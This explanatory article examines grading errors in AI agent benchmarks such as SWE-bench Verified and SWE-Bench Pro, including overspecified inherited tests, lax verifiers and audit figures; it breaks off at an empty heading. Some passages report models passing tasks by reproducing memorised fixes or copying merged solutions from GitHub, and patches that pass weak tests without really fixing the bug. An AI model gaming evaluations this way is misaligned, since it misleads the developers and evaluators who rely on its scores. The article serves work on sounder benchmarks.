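# Grading errors in benchmarks for AI agents: inherited tests, disagreement between judges and verifiers, and the reading of very low success rates

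## How agent attempts are graded and what counts as a grading error

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a booking system. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. A rollout, or trial, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final state the agent leaves behind. The main reported result is usually the share of trials that passed.

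People rarely grade agent attempts, because a benchmark can have hundreds of tasks and developers rerun it for every new model. In most cases, the grader is a verifier, a program that runs tests or inspects the final state. In others, it is a judge, usually a second language model that reads the rollout or its result. Verifiers and judges both reject some good work and accept some bad work, and these errors count toward the score just as real failures and successes do.

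### One coding task from prompt to score

The usual procedure for grading coding agents comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which built its tasks from bug reports and their fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub. A small task from SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 of these tasks, illustrates the procedure. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) prints the task's prompt and test.

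The task concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `kernS` converts a string into a mathematical expression. A user had reported that the string `(2*x)/(x-1)` made the function crash, because the code read the variable `kern` before assigning it a value. The agent receives this report and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the tests or the human-written fix that the maintainers merged (the reference solution, or gold patch). The agent searches the code, edits some files and stops. Its edits form a patch, and only the patch is graded.

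The benchmark's software then applies the patch to the original code and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. In this example, the new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the human fix, and they check whether the patch has broken other parts of the library. Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 further tests per task for existing functionality. The attempt passes only if every test passes. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder benchmark of the same type, also requires both sets to pass.

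Attempts receive no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt that yields no valid patch all count as the same failure. This rule affects errors unevenly, because one unreasonable test among fifty is enough to reject a correct patch, while an incorrect patch must pass all fifty to be accepted.

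OpenAI's annotators were asked whether the tests reject valid solutions. They gave the `kernS` test the best possible rating because it would accept any valid solution. However, a patch that handled only this string and left the bug in place for similar inputs would also satisfy the new assertion.

### Other ways of grading

Many tasks leave no patch to test, so the verifier checks the state of a database or an application instead. An agent can end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. On τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a bank, the verifier can compare the final database with the one that the reference solution produces. Depending on the task, it also checks for expected calls or for required information in the agent's messages.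 OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, uses scripts to inspect the final state of a virtual machine. WorkArena checks records and fields in the business software ServiceNow. When a verifier compares states, the reference has to cover every state that a successful agent could reach, or the verifier will reject some successful attempts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes this requirement in its checklist for benchmark builders.

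When the task is a question, the grader can compare the agent's answer with a reference string. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can easily be too rigid. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, the grader penalised "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5's score on this benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after repairs. The repairs also covered ambiguous and irreproducible tasks, and the rerun used a less restrictive scaffold (the software around the model that supplies its tools), so fixing the string comparison accounts for only part of the rise.

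A model judge suits answers that can take many acceptable forms, because it can accept a paraphrase that string matching would reject. But its verdicts can vary between runs, and its developers have to calibrate it against human graders. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses a single judge for all its tasks to score each answer against a list of factual claims. Some benchmarks mix methods. WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, combines string matching with checks on URLs and page state.

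A grader can catch only the errors that show up in the evidence it receives. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists this evidence for several benchmarks. A τ²-bench verifier gets the messages and the database before and after the attempt. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the verifier gets only the file system that the agent leaves behind. If a task required the agent to get a customer's confirmation before issuing a refund, a verifier that reads only final files could not check whether the agent did so, because the confirmation would be in the conversation.

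### False passes and false fails

A verdict can be wrong in two ways.

| | Grader passes the attempt | Grader fails the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt is correct** | true pass | false fail |
| **Attempt is incorrect** | false pass | true fail |

The special-cased `kernS` patch would be a false pass. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a false fail from a real WebArena rollout. The agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts of a books forum, but the benchmark recorded a failure.

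Two rates summarise a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of correct attempts that it passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect attempts that it fails. The false pass rate is one minus specificity. The following counts are invented.

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Incorrect** | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| **Total** | 84 | 116 | 200 |

The grader passed 72 of the 80 successful trials, a sensitivity of 90%. It failed 108 of the 120 unsuccessful ones, so its specificity is also 90% and its false pass rate is 10%. In total it misjudged 20 of the 200 trials, or 10%. The recorded success rate of 42% (84/200) is still close to the true rate of 40% (80/200), because the 12 false passes and 8 false fails mostly cancel out.

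Sensitivity and specificity are calculated along the rows of the table. The columns give the share of each verdict that is wrong, which is 12 of the 84 passes (14%) and 8 of the 116 fails (7%). Published audits mostly report column figures, because auditors start from verdicts. Dong and colleagues examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 16 (10.7%) were false fails. Because the sample contained no passes, the audit could not detect false passes or measure the graders' sensitivity, which depends on how many correct attempts passed. Column figures also change with the agent's ability, even when the grader stays the same, because a stronger agent produces more correct attempts that could be wrongly failed and fewer incorrect ones that could be wrongly passed.

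### Defective tasks, misgraded trials and wrong scores

Reports of benchmark errors count different things, which are not interchangeable. A task is defective if its prompt, environment or grader has a flaw that can produce a wrong result. A trial is misgraded if its verdict is wrong. A benchmark score is wrong by the amount it differs from the share of trials that actually succeeded.

A defective task can still grade some attempts correctly. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, describes a task from the web framework Django. Its tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the prompt does not explicitly ask for. Imagine three attempts at this task. Agent A adds working behaviour under a different name and fails, which is a false fail. Agent B happens to choose the name `edit_only`,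 gets the behaviour right and passes. Agent C changes nothing useful and fails. Only Agent A is graded incorrectly. GPT-5.2 resembled Agent B in practice. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and on the Django task its written reasoning mentions the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it. It passed because it had memorized the published code, and a solution written without that memory would probably have failed.

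Lenient tasks also accept some wrong attempts and reject others. Zhang and colleagues made near-misses from the reference solutions of 146 τ²-bench tasks by removing one step or slightly changing one argument. On 33 tasks, the verifier accepted at least one near-miss, though it correctly rejected an agent that did nothing. On those 33 tasks, it still rejected 53% of a task's near-misses on average.

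Some defects do not fit the two-by-two table. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. No attempt could have been correct, so a verdict of "fail" describes the final state accurately but gives no information about the agent. Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question, from outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the task was done. Dong and colleagues found seven broken tasks of this general kind among their 150 failures, and counting them raises the share of wrong verdicts from 10.7% to 15.3%.

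In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and regraded the 30 leading agents' 11,041 previously passing patches.

| Level | Result under the stronger tests |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 251 of 500 (50.2%) had at least one passing patch that now failed |
| Trials | 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) now failed |
| Score | the top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% |

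Reading the 50.2% as the error rate on passing trials would overstate that rate by a factor of two and a half. The figures also depend on the new tests, which a language model wrote, being correct. Yu and colleagues inspected these tests manually, found that those for 53 tasks were tied to details of the reference solution, and corrected them before calculating the figures above. A more cautious estimate, which excludes those 53 tasks, is 206 weak tasks and 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total.

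A few misgraded trials can change how agents rank. Before an earlier regrading, *UTBoost* (2025), Amazon's agent led SWE-bench Verified with 55% and an agent called devlo followed with 54.2%, a gap of four tasks in 500. Better tests exposed seven erroneous patches from Amazon's agent and three from devlo, which left the two tied.

### Correct by what standard

Every count so far assumes that someone can tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. Researchers judge correctness by at least three standards: whether the patch behaves as the prompt states, whether it does what the original change's author intended, and whether a maintainer would merge it. The same patch can meet one of these standards and fail another.

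According to its entry on the task registry Harbor, the coding benchmark DeepSWE uses verifiers that test the behaviour described in the prompt and accept any solution whose observable behaviour is correct, whatever its internal names or structure. This seems the fairest standard for an agent that has only the prompt to go on. But prompts leave gaps, and readers fill them differently. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) discuss an issue that mentions a failure with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. They deliberately read such cases strictly and marked the task as erroneous, but another reviewer might think the extension to minutes obvious. They estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified are invalid, with the lower end more likely under a looser criterion. By Anthropic's rule of thumb that two experts working independently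 should reach the same verdict on a good task, the room for disagreement over negative minutes is itself a warning sign.

The author's intention is harder to observe, so researchers usually take the merged fix as evidence of it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) distinguishes "plausible" patches, which pass the tests, from correct ones, using the original developer's patch as the reference. The prompt can leave out much of what the author intended. In another SymPy task, the original change repaired three faults in a function called `nthroot_mod`, and its tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only one. OpenAI found that models often repair the described fault properly and then fail on the others. These verdicts are false fails if the prompt is the standard, but they are right if the standard is the author's intention, because the work is incomplete.

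The tests themselves can also serve as the standard. Zhang and colleagues note that on SWE-bench Verified, the tests attached to the original change define correctness. Taken literally, this makes the verifier's error rate zero by definition, so there are no grading errors to audit.

Maintainers judge a patch on more than whether it works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a human or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although all had once been merged, so their standard is noisy as well as strict. After adjusting for that human baseline, the agents' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test-based score. Some of the gap came from patches that failed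 to solve the issue or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others for code quality, such as verbosity or disregard for the repository's conventions. Those patches may do everything the prompt asked, so they count as false passes only if "correct" means fit to merge.

Human labels can also be disputed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 rollouts that another project's annotators had labelled successful and, under its own guidelines, counted 8 of them as failures. It reports this as a false positive rate of about 0.27, but the denominator is labelled successes, so the rate corresponds to the 12 wrong passes out of 84 in the table of invented counts, not to the 12 out of 120. Whether those 8 labels were mistakes depends on which project's guidelines define success.

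## Why tests inherited from pull requests reject correct work

To grade SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues reused the tests that came with each fix in 12 open-source Python projects. A fix in these projects usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review and then merge. The contributor normally adds tests for the new behaviour to the same pull request.

These tests are convenient for a benchmark builder because they are already written, a program can run them as often as needed, and they come from a real change to software that people use. The fail-to-pass check confirms that they are relevant to the fix. Programs can do most of the collecting, and some datasets now hold tens of thousands of such tasks.

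However, the check compares each test with only one correct solution, the merged one, so it cannot reveal a test that would reject a different correct solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, traces the problem to the original purpose of the tests. Contributors write them to validate one change, often after a long exchange with maintainers, and have no reason to make them accept every other correct solution.

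A task from the original SWE-bench, which OpenAI used as an example in 2024, shows the effect of that exchange. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored its `copy` parameter and asked whether they were missing something. An agent that reads this could reasonably make the parameter work. The test passes only if the function warns that `copy` is deprecated, in the exact wording that the developers settled on in a pull request discussion the agent never sees.

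Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give reviewers a way to check any task for this problem. The reviewer imagines competent developers who work in the repository and have read the prompt, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The tests are overspecified if they would reject any reasonable, correct fix these developers might write.

### How a correct patch fails

In the clearest cases, the tests require a name that the prompt never mentions. In one task, a user reports that pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams from Python code, ignores type hints. The merged fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent puts the same logic in an existing function or gives its helper a different name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. OpenAI notes that many valid solutions fail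 this way. The Django task that requires a parameter named `edit_only` has the same fault.

Other tests require a particular value that the prompt leaves open. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django task about a date-selection widget that crashes when someone submits a very large year. The task is to stop the crash, and the issue does not specify what the widget should return, but the test accepts only the string `0-0-0`. For other invalid dates, the widget already returns what the user entered. A patch that does the same for very large years prevents the crash but fails the test. In a second Django task, the test compares a stored setting with the integer 255, so a patch that stores the text "255" fails even though the resulting web page is identical.

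A similar case in SWE-Bench Pro comes from vuls, a security scanner. The task is to list the applications installed on a Mac, including one whose name the scanner cannot read. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agent configurations followed the prompt, fell back on the application's directory name and returned `Sample.app`. The test expects `Sample` because the merged code strips the suffix, a step the prompt did not mention.

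OpenAI calls tests that enforce such details "narrow" and tests that check functionality the prompt does not ask for "wide". Its example of a wide test is the SymPy task about `nthroot_mod`, whose pull request closed three issues, while the prompt includes the text of only one. Wide tests can also come from a single issue. In a Django task that Aggarwal and Hu examined, a user wants the administration page to show stored JSON data as valid JSON and suggests calling an existing method, `prepare_value`. The inherited test also covers a dictionary that cannot be stored as JSON, and requires the page to display it in Python's own notation. Patches that follow the user's suggestion raise an error on this input. When Aggarwal and Hu removed the extra case, all 20 of the failed patches they regraded passed.

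Sometimes the prompt and the test contradict each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the prompt calls for one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent can pass only by disobeying the prompt. A task from the code checker pylint is nearly as bad. The issue is a request to follow a standard that puts data under `~/.local/share/`, but the test accepts only the cache directory. None of the 30 leading submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied solved it, and all 30 patches passed once the test accepted other sensible locations.

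A correct patch can also fail because of the files and settings around a test. Many tests read a fixture, a file of sample data or settings stored in the repository. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, every correct patch has to update a configuration fixture, and the hidden tests come with their own edit to the same file. The original grading program did not restore the fixture before applying that edit, so the two edits conflicted and the program reported a failure without running the tests. Dan and colleagues counted 44 runs by two models that failed because of such conflicts.

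They also found 16 tasks in which the list of required tests names a whole file, such as a file of calendar tests, instead of only the tests that the fix should affect. A correct patch can then fail because of an unrelated or unstable test in that file. In another task, a required test could not run because the container lacked a piece of security software, and the grading program counted the skipped test as a failure. Other tests fail because they are out of date. In February 2026 Scale Labs removed such tests from SWE-Bench Pro, including some that required the year to be 2025.

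Environment faults of this sort also affect SWE-bench Verified, and evaluators have responded by dropping tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organization leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, for example because their tests need network access. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers therefore do not always calculate their scores over the same number of tasks.

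### The human screening of 2024

OpenAI knew about many of these faults when it created SWE-bench Verified. In 2024 it hired 93 developers experienced in Python to read 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Each task went to three developers, who separately rated how clear the issue was and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They used a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant that the task should be left out of the benchmark.

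The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for unclear prompts. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks because of these and other major problems. About 540 remained, and OpenAI chose 500 of them, keeping as many of the harder ones as it could.

The 61.1% probably overestimates how many tests were unfair, because one severe rating out of three was enough to flag a task. If each annotator independently objected to 10% of sound tasks by mistake, at least one of the three would object to 27% of them. OpenAI accepted the removal of some sound tasks in exchange for more confidence in those that remained.

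The screening removed many tasks that agents could not reasonably solve. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of that rise could have come from a larger share of easy tasks, so OpenAI also compared scores within each level of difficulty, and they rose there too.

### What the 59.4% figure measures

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

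OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had material defects. The percentages convert to whole tasks as follows.

| Defect | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The audit therefore found defects in about 16% of the benchmark. Press reports often applied the 59.4% figure for the audited tasks to the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, for example, stated that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. OpenAI's own summary is also slightly imprecise, because it describes the full 59.4% as having tests that reject correct submissions. The narrow and wide categories add up to only 54.3%, or 75 tasks, and the post does not explain what was wrong with the other seven.

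The defect rate among the audited tasks is high because OpenAI chose tasks that models kept failing. Capable models solve most sound tasks, so the ones they keep failing include a large share of defective ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the sample can show which mechanisms cause wrong verdicts, but estimating how common they are in the whole benchmark would need a representative sample.

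The 16% figure is a minimum because nobody in this audit reviewed the other 362 tasks, and a task can have an unfair test even if o3 passes it regularly. Brand and Denain's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are invalid now looks low, although they used a different definition and method.

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge all 500 tasks. The judges saw the prompt and the tests, but not the repository or the merged fix. A task counted as overspecified only if both judges flagged it, and 117 tasks (23%) did. Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on 206 tasks that earlier evidence had marked as overspecified or fine. Together, the judges caught 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 fine ones. These were clear cases, though, so the error rates on borderline tasks could be considerably higher.

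The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading submissions solved, compared with 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them solved. This pattern would explain OpenAI's high rate. Difficulty accounts for some of the gap, because the judges flagged harder tasks more often. But at every difficulty level, agents' solve rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks than on the others.

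A low success rate does not prove that the failing patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the requirements that the judges had flagged. They then regraded old patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Each loosened test still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass with the merged fix and with the patches that had passed before. Of 2,186 failed patches on flagged tasks, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

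Some of those patches are surely wrong, since loosening any test lets more patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu measured this effect by forcing the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. In most of the cases they inspected, the patch fixed the reported example but missed a related one. When the model could leave tests alone and did not see the judges' objections, it changed no tests on the unflagged tasks but loosened tests on 82 of the 108 flagged tasks that had failed patches to regrade. That result is less independent than it looks, because the same model had served as one of the judges.

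If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 solved tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound. Even half the median gain would exceed the gaps between neighbouring places on the leaderboard, where the top 30 submissions range from 353 to 396 solved tasks.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had designed with some of these problems in mind. Scale AI collected pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a repository) in which new tests went from failing to passing. Human experts then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, and sometimes an interface naming the functions to create. They aimed to give agents enough information to reproduce the behaviour of the merged fix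 without dictating the implementation. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks: 731 public ones, 858 that Scale AI holds back, and 276 from the private code of startups. The tasks are also larger, and their merged fixes average 107 lines across four files.

The added requirements should reduce unfair failures, because more of what a test enforces appears in the prompt. But the tests still came from the original changes. Scale Labs says people checked the tests for relevance and flakiness (results that vary between identical runs), but a test that passes both checks can still reject a different correct solution. A longer merged fix also contains more choices of name, format and structure that a test could enforce.

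OpenAI audited the public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter first read the prompts, tests and model attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews:

- In the agent-assisted review, AI agents with access to the repository ran tests and inspected failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This path judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
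- In the human review, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they read the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI rounds these results to about 30%. It also reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agent-assisted categories in 74% of cases. This figure measures overlap in the type of defect, not agreement on whether a task was broken.

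The audit renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and replaced wide tests with "underspecified prompts", which puts the fault in the prompt instead of the test. It added categories for misleading prompts and for low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass. Low-coverage tests explain most of the difference between the engineers' count of 249 defective tasks and the agent-assisted review's count of 200. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, or about 69, and the agent-assisted review chose it in 4.1%, or about 30. Without those tasks, the counts are about 180 and 170, so the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks have the other defects.

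The available audits of whole tasks compare as follows.

| Benchmark | Audit | Tasks judged defective | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (500) | OpenAI, 138 tasks only | 82 | 16% |
| Verified (500) | Aggarwal and Hu, overspecified tests only | 117 | 23% |
| Pro, public (731) | OpenAI, agent-assisted | 200 | 27% |
| Pro, public (731) | OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34% |
| Pro, public (731) | Aggarwal and Hu, overspecified tests only | 258 | 35% |

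The figures for Pro are higher than those for Verified, though the two are not exactly comparable. OpenAI screened every public task in Pro but only the frequently failed tasks in Verified. Aggarwal and Hu used the same method for both, but they had no set of known fair tasks for Pro, so they could not measure how often their judges wrongly flagged Pro tasks.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in the same post, five months after making it, and did not name a replacement. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

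### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

The best score on the public Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones.

A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound by the audit's agent-assisted count, so at least 56 of the tasks it passed must be broken. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, which raises the minimum to 105. The true numbers are probably higher, because no model is likely to have solved every sound task.

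Low-coverage tests can explain part of this, since they are too easy to pass. But only about 30 tasks have such tests by the first count and 69 by the second, so at least 26 to 36 of the passes must have come from tasks whose main defect was an overly strict test, or an underspecified or misleading prompt.

An agent can pass such a task by making the same choice as the original developer. The unstated requirement often follows convention, and the agent can see from the surrounding code how the project usually names things or words its errors. On Verified, the 30 leading submissions solved 31% of the overspecified tasks on average. In each of the four tasks that Aggarwal and Hu counted as wrongly flagged, a test enforces a choice the prompt leaves open, such as an exact error message or the order of a list. Nearly all agents happen to make the choice the test requires, so the test misgrades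 almost none of them, though it may be unfair in principle.

An agent can also pass by reproducing the original fix from memory. The merged fix always passes the inherited tests, however arbitrary their requirements, so a model that remembers it gains most on the tasks where an independent solution is likely to fail. In OpenAI's February audit, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change to a Django login function when given only the task's identifier and a fragment of its description. The same probing found fewer and milder cases of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

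Copying was a larger problem on Pro than memorization, at least where agents could reach the internet. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the merged solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They also cite a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

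None of this shows how much skill, guessing, memory and copying each contributed to the 80.3%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its findings on Verified and Pro without the labels for individual tasks. With those labels, outside researchers could compare any model's passes on sound tasks with its passes on broken ones.

### The repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro

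SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026 by Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI, is the closest thing to a reply from the original benchmark's builders. Jeff Da, one of its two lead authors, also worked on the original. The team cites OpenAI's estimate of 30% without disputing it, but changed a much larger share of the public tasks. It repaired 391 of the 731 and discarded 89, leaving 642.

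| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the prompt does not state | 119 | 22 |
| Prompt contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Grading setup or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Prompt gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 affected tasks are 66% of the public set, but this doesn't mean that 66% of verdicts were wrong. Almost half of the 480 are repairs to the grading setup, many of which only limited the grading program to the relevant tests so that it would not run out of time or memory. The first two rows are closer to what OpenAI counted as strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts. Those rows contain 156 tasks, or 21% of the public set, which is close to the 170 to 180 tasks in OpenAI's audit.

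Dan and colleagues kept the tests and changed the prompts, the opposite of Aggarwal and Hu's repair. If a test checked a behaviour that the merged fix added, the revised prompt had to state that behaviour, but not how the original developer had implemented it. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the merged fix was written, because stating that in the prompt would have given away the solution.

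A loosened test can accept wrong work. For example, the new pylint test would accept `/tmp/pylint` as a storage location, which nothing in the issue supports. A fuller prompt avoids that risk, but it makes the task more like following a detailed specification and can leak the answer. To check that an edited prompt was sufficient, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer implement it without seeing the original task or the merged fix. They kept the edit only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. The original construction had no second correct solution written independently, and this check adds only one per edited prompt.

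Dan and colleagues corrected the prompts of a group of 27 tasks. Before the corrections, every agent configuration they tested had failed 18 of these tasks. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18. For example, no system had solved the vuls task until the prompt stated that the `.app` suffix should be removed, and then all five did. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence of the models' ability to write the code.

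Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the full set of 642 tasks. The rise from 80.3% on the old version doesn't measure the effect of the repairs alone, because the models are newer and some tasks were discarded. Each remaining task has been solved by at least one frontier system, so none is impossible. Some tests may still reject correct solutions, and blocking the network does not stop a model from using fixes it memorized in training.

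## How weak checks accept incorrect work

Inherited tests can also be too easy to pass, such as the low-coverage tests OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. Researchers who re-examine passing patches find weak tests on many tasks. Benchmarks that inspect a database or compare text have their own weaknesses.

### Tests that cover only part of the behaviour

As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Arctic-SWE*, the tests in a pull request usually guard against the bug coming back. They were not designed to reject incorrect fixes that someone else might try.

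In one SymPy task, a user reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off raises the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates are real. The merged fix corrects how the library detects imaginary numbers. The agent CodeStory instead made the library skip this detection whenever evaluation is off. Its patch removes the error and passes the tests, but the library then also accepts points with imaginary coordinates. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* exposed the fault with a test that creates such a point.

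In a task from the plotting library seaborn, a function must handle missing data in two columns, x and y. The inherited test removes values from both columns in the same rows. According to *UTBoost*, a patch by IBM's agent passed this test but raised an error when only x had missing values.

Whether a pass is false can again depend on the standard of correctness. One Django task is to change how the framework passes a database password to another program. The merged fix converts the password to text first, but the inherited test uses only a password that is already text. Yu and colleagues count 25 passing patches as wrong because the patches omit the conversion and fail on a numeric password. The patches are wrong by the standard of the merged fix, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention numeric passwords.

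SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that the project's other test files cover. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* ran all the projects' test files on 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. Not counting failures on unstable tests or tests of coding style, 68 patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. This weakness is relatively easy to fix because nobody has to write new tests.

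### Checks that an idle or careless agent can satisfy

In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues published an assessment of ten agent benchmarks. Their figures describe the benchmarks as they stood then.

The best-known case is τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. The verifier checked that the database had not changed, so an agent that returned an empty response also passed. That agent scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

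Zhu and colleagues say that this flaw inflates performance estimates by 38%, but that is the most an agent could gain from it. An agent that reads the rules and refuses those tasks deserves to pass, but the verifier also passes an agent that does nothing. The 38% is better read as a baseline, because an airline score near it is no evidence of skill.

Loose text matching lets an agent pass by writing too much. Some τ-bench tasks require a particular string in the agent's messages, so an agent that printed the whole database passed those as well, which raised its scores to 40% and 9.6%. WebArena had the same weakness because its substring check ignores the rest of the answer. Its model judge also accepted an empty reply on tasks where the right answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that these flaws inflated WebArena results by 1.4% to 5.2%.

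A verifier can also accept a sign of success that can appear even when the agent has failed. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. For one kind of attack, its verifier searched the database log for a certain command without checking that the database had executed it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

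Their largest finding about program tests concerns KernelBench, where models write kernels, small programs for graphics processors. The verifier runs each kernel and a correct reference on random inputs and compares the outputs. The numbers vary, but the data's shape and memory layout do not, so a kernel that fails on other shapes can still pass. Some functions also vary too little with their inputs to reveal errors. For example, `relu(x-2)` returns zero for every x below 2, so a kernel that always returns zero matches a working one on those inputs.

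To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests to detect those flaws. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on a published collection of generated kernels. The original verifier had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. This figure applies only to that collection, and another model might make fewer of the mistakes that the verifier misses.

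More random inputs would probably not have solved the problem. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used test inputs to choose among 64 candidate solutions to programming contest problems. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 of the benchmark's own inputs led to better choices than 64 random ones, because few random inputs make right and wrong programs behave differently.

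### Answers within the agent's reach

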